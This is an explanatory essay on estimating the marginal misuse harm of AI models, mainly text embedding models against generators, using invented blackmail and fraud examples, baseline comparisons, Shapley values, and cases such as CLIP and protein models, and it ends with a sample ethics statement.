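### Calculating the added harm

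Anterola and colleagues give a formula for the last steps of the calculation, which they designed for hacking and biological weapons. It works for any kind of model:

$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j\,p_j\,h_j - N_j^0\,p_j^0\,h_j^0 \right)$$

For each avenue *j*, *N* is the number of attempts per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. The superscript 0 marks the same quantities in a world without the model.

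In an invented example, blackmailers without an embedding model try to unmask 1,000 forum users a year, succeed with 5% of them and take $2,000 from each victim, for a total of $100,000. With the model, they try 3,000 users and succeed with 10%, for a total of $600,000. The model therefore adds $500,000 of harm a year through this kind of misuse.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names ways a model can raise these numbers. "Volume uplift" means more attempts, "efficacy uplift" a higher chance of success, and "target uplift" more valuable or better-defended victims. Embedding models seem most likely to increase volume and improve targeting, because they can compare and sort large amounts of text for little money. Without generating any text, an embedding model could help the blackmailers pick out users with more to lose. If they then took $5,000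 from each instead of $2,000, the harm would rise to $1.5 million.

Real estimates are far less certain than these figures suggest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges thousands of times and recalculates the harm each time. In the blackmail example, if the number of attempts with the model ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 and the success rate from 6% to 15%, the added harm could be anywhere from $80,000 to $1.7 million. Most draws would fall well inside those limits because the extremes seldom coincide.

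Even the harm without AI can be hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to give any number.

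Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for text embedding models. Even generative models are rarely tested thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one that had gone through all four kinds of evaluation it recommends.

A relative comparison may be possible even when the absolute harm is unknown. *MARIA* (2025) recommends this approach for companies that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but can't tell how often either one is wrong. To study misuse, a researcher could assign two groups the same task, such as matching test accounts whose owners have agreed to take part, and give only one group the embedding model. The difference in success rates would measure how much the model helps, but not how many people would attempt such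 misuse.

### How the baseline can reverse the ranking

Suppose an embedding model can be misused in three ways, which add 1, 2 and 20 units of harm a year, or 23 in total. A generative language model can be misused in eight ways, which add 2 units each, or 16 in total. The embedding model adds more harm even though it can be misused in fewer ways.

These invented figures are for a case where nobody already has a similar model of either kind. Suppose instead that people can already download another embedding model, which would cause nine-tenths of the same harm on each avenue. The new embedding model then adds only the remaining tenth, while the generator still adds 16. If people can also download a similar generator for free, the new generator adds only a tenth of its harm, or 1.6.

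| What people already have | Harm added by the embedding model | Harm added by the generator | Which adds more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model | 23 | 16 | Embedding model |
| A similar embedding model | 2.3 | 16 | Generator |
| Similar models of both kinds | 2.3 | 1.6 | Embedding model |

The top row is about the misuse risk that a kind of technology has added to the world, so it suits a general claim such as "embedding models have fewer avenues for malicious behaviour". The bottom row is about the risk that one more release would add today, so it suits an ethics statement about a new model. An author who switches between the two rows without saying so can make almost any model look safe.

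*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews the safety policies of major AI developers and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use to measure marginal risk. It warns that if each developer compares its model with the riskiest ones already available, every model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if ten embedding models released one after another each added a seemingly negligible 2 units of harm, together they would add 20.

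*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects marginal risk as a standard for decisions. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would obviously not make this acceptable. But the objection is to using marginal risk to justify a release. A developer still needs to know what a release would change, and can report the harm against both baselines so that readers see the total as well as the increase.

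There are also practical reasons to be careful about subtracting what other models can do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions under which an existing risky model would make a second one harmless:

- Malicious people know about the existing model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two together.

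The last condition is the most doubtful for embedding models. Even if a generative model can do everything an embedding model does, a person may achieve more with both than with the generative model alone.

For example, Wallace et al. (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss with several models that people could already use. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and perhaps slightly better on biology than other open models. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add limited harm. The tests measured ability, so inferring actual harm from them took judgement, but readers can see the evidence behind that judgement.

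Such assessments can also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models that search for software flaws added little risk, partly because attackers already had automated tools for this. By 2026 Google had reported an attacker with a previously unknown exploit that AI had probably helped to develop. This doesn't prove the earlier assessment wrong, since the model may not have been open, but anyone relying on that assessment now should check it again first.

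### What the pruning method added

When Thennal D K and colleagues published their layer-cutting method in October 2024, people who might have misused it could already download many embedding models, both small encoders of BERT's generation and large generative models converted to produce embeddings.

The method's smallest models have between 0.93 and 2.54 billion weights. In their section on limitations, Thennal D K and colleagues acknowledge that these are still generally larger than traditional encoders, nearly all of which have fewer than a billion. Take the censor with 100 million posts to screen, under the same assumptions as before:

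| Embedding model | Weights | Cost of embedding every post |
|---|---|---|
| Made from Llama 3 8B, no layers removed | 7.5 billion | $833 |
| Made from Llama 3 8B, deeper cut | 1.18 billion | $131 |
| Encoder the size of the larger BERT | 0.34 billion | $38 |

The method saves the censor about $700 if he insists on a model made from Llama, but an older encoder would cost him less than a third as much as the pruned model.

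He might still prefer the pruned model if its embeddings are sufficiently better for his purpose. That looks doubtful for matching writing styles, because a small masked encoder did about as well as a larger converted generator in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The advantage could be larger for other kinds of misuse, but nobody has measured it.

The method therefore probably adds little misuse risk, because cheap embedding models were already available, not for the reason the paper gives. The added risk would be small even if embedding models could be misused in more ways than generators, but not if the method made some new ability cheap for the first time.

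### When a retriever and a generator work together

Take the fraudster with a stolen archive of a million emails, who can search it with an embedding model and write his messages with a generator. The number of victims, again invented, depends on which tools he has:

| Tools | Victims |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 2 |
| Embedding model only | 10 |
| Generator only | 6 |
| Both models | 40 |

One way to measure a model's contribution is to remove it and see what changes. Removing the embedding model reduces the number of victims from 40 to 6, so it prevents 34 frauds. Removing the generator prevents 30. The sum is 64, more than the 40 victims, because most of the frauds need both models and are counted twice.

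The counts can also add up to far less than the total. If either model alone would have led to 38 victims, removing one would prevent only 2 cases, and each developer could truthfully say that its model made almost no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this with a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every operator liable.

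One way to get shares that add up to the total is to average each model's contribution over the two orders in which the models could be added. With the figures in the table, the embedding model adds 8 victims if it comes first and 34 if it comes second, an average of 21. The generator adds 4 or 30, an average of 17. The two averages sum to 38, the number of victims beyond the original 2. Economists call these averages Shapley values. They split a total fairly, but they don't show what would happen if one of the models disappeared.

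A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a different number, the harm it adds over the next best tool, because a fraudster who can't get the model will use that tool instead. If keyword search plus the generator would lead to 32 victims, the embedding model adds 8, not 34. Experiments that remove a component without replacing it exaggerate how much it matters in practice.

Published experiments rarely include all the combinations needed to compare misuse risk across kinds of model. The deanonymisation test by Lermen and colleagues, for instance, doesn't show how well the generator's reasoning would have worked with a different search method.

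These numbers are useful for deciding where to intervene, but they don't establish who is to blame. The fraudster chose to combine the tools, and whoever sold him the archive may have contributed more than either developer. But if an email provider can prevent the theft of the archive, that stops the fraud whichever models he has.

Testing each model separately can miss the risk from using them together. In the table, a retriever's developer would see 10 victims and a generator's developer 6, and neither would expect the 40 that result when both are used. For this reason, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from an AI industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends testing general AI systems and specialised biological tools in combination.

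### Protective uses

Encoders also prevent harm. A company can use one to recognise harmful requests before they reach a chatbot, and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's writing was an encoder. A comparison should probably report such benefits separately from the harm instead of combining the two into a single figure.

Subtracting the harm a model prevents from the harm it adds would hide too much. If an embedding model adds 23 units of harm and filters built on it prevent 30, the net figure is −7, and the model appears to have no misuse problem. But a chatbot's filter doesn't help the people whose accounts a stalker links with the embedding model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* recommends that reviewers of biological AI models score risks and benefits before combining them in an overall assessment, which at least keeps both visible. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their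 framework covers only risk and can't by itself settle whether to release a model.

Benefits also need to be measured against a baseline, because a model's total benefits aren't comparable with its marginal harm. If companies could already build a filter on an older encoder that prevents 28 of those 30 units, the new model's marginal benefit is only 2 units.

### Image encoders and image generators

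OpenAI tested CLIP, which can match a photograph to a description, for surveillance uses when it introduced the model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP picked the right description for 91.8% of images from surveillance cameras. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when the choices included a wrong description close to the right one, and CLIP did little better than chance at detecting small details.

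CLIP did better at recognising celebrities. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that one version named the right person 56.4% of the time when choosing from 100 people and 38.4% when choosing from 2,000. OpenAI had not trained it on a set of labelled faces for this task. It learned the names and faces from its general training data, so the result applies to famous people and not to strangers.

The added risk depends on what the user already has. A police force with a purpose-built face recognition service gains little from CLIP, but a person with a large collection of photographs and no such service might gain more. *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) warns that image search engines built on models like CLIP could work as face recognition engines without anyone planning it.

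Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators add considerable risk of sexual images being made of people without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a generator can be adapted to one particular person and then takes no skill to use. By early 2024 there had been several real cases, and the models were almost impossible to withdraw because they ran on ordinary laptops and phones.

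On this evidence, an open image generator is more dangerous than CLIP. But face recognition models are, like CLIP, image encoders, and police and governments have used them on a very large scale. Ranking them against image generators would mean deciding how many wrongful or repressive arrests are as bad as one fake sexual image. The formula can add up harms only if they are in the same unit, so here it is more honest to report them separately.

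The two kinds of image model also overlap. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, uses a text encoder from CLIP to process the user's prompt.

### Protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters, so developers can train models on them much as they train language models on text. Some of these models produce embeddings of proteins for other programs to analyse, and others propose new sequences.

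*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* states that its embedding models for viral proteins pose "substantially lower biosecurity risk" than generative models such as Evo, because they produce embeddings and were trained to predict single positions instead of whole sequences. Warner and colleagues made almost the same argument for ModernBERT, a text model.

The embedding models were trained on sequences that include those of human pathogens. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers of Evo, a generative model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The embedding models may still be safer, but because the training data also differ, output format alone can't establish this.

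*Protein Set Transformer*, which presents another embedding model for viruses, makes a better case for low risk. It notes that only 0.2% of the viruses in the model's training data infect humans. The model could still have learned something dangerous, but other researchers can check the figure and debate what it implies.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 as high concern. Several received that rating for abilities such as predicting which mutations might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. Such predictions can matter even if the tool never proposes a sequence, because someone could use them to choose among sequences from another source. The Frontier Model Forum instead emphasises tools for design and engineering, and sets many analytic tools aside. Neither organisation publishes a direct comparison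 of embedding models and generators.

A model can also change roles after its release. EvolutionaryScale developed ESM Cambrian and presented it as a family of embedding models parallel to its generator, ESM3. The research organisation Biohub now offers ESM Cambrian as part of an open system for predicting and designing proteins, and reports that training a model only to predict amino acids taught it enough to "generate functional proteins from scratch". Biohub says on its *ESM Cambrian* page that a safety team assesses models before release. For a model like this, an assessment that considered only embeddings would have missed its most important later use.

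### An ethics statement that an author could defend

Few authors of embedding papers could carry out the whole procedure. They can still name the misuses their work might help with, specify a baseline and admit what they haven't tested. For a paper about making embedding models cheaper, four sentences are enough:

> Our method makes text embedding models cheaper to train and run, which could help people search stolen text, link pseudonymous accounts or infer personal characteristics. We expect it to add little to these risks because similar models are already free to download and smaller encoders cost less to run, but we have not measured the effect. We have not tested whether our models can match authors by writing style or whether further training would enable them to generate text. We make no claim about whether embedding models are generally safer than generative models.
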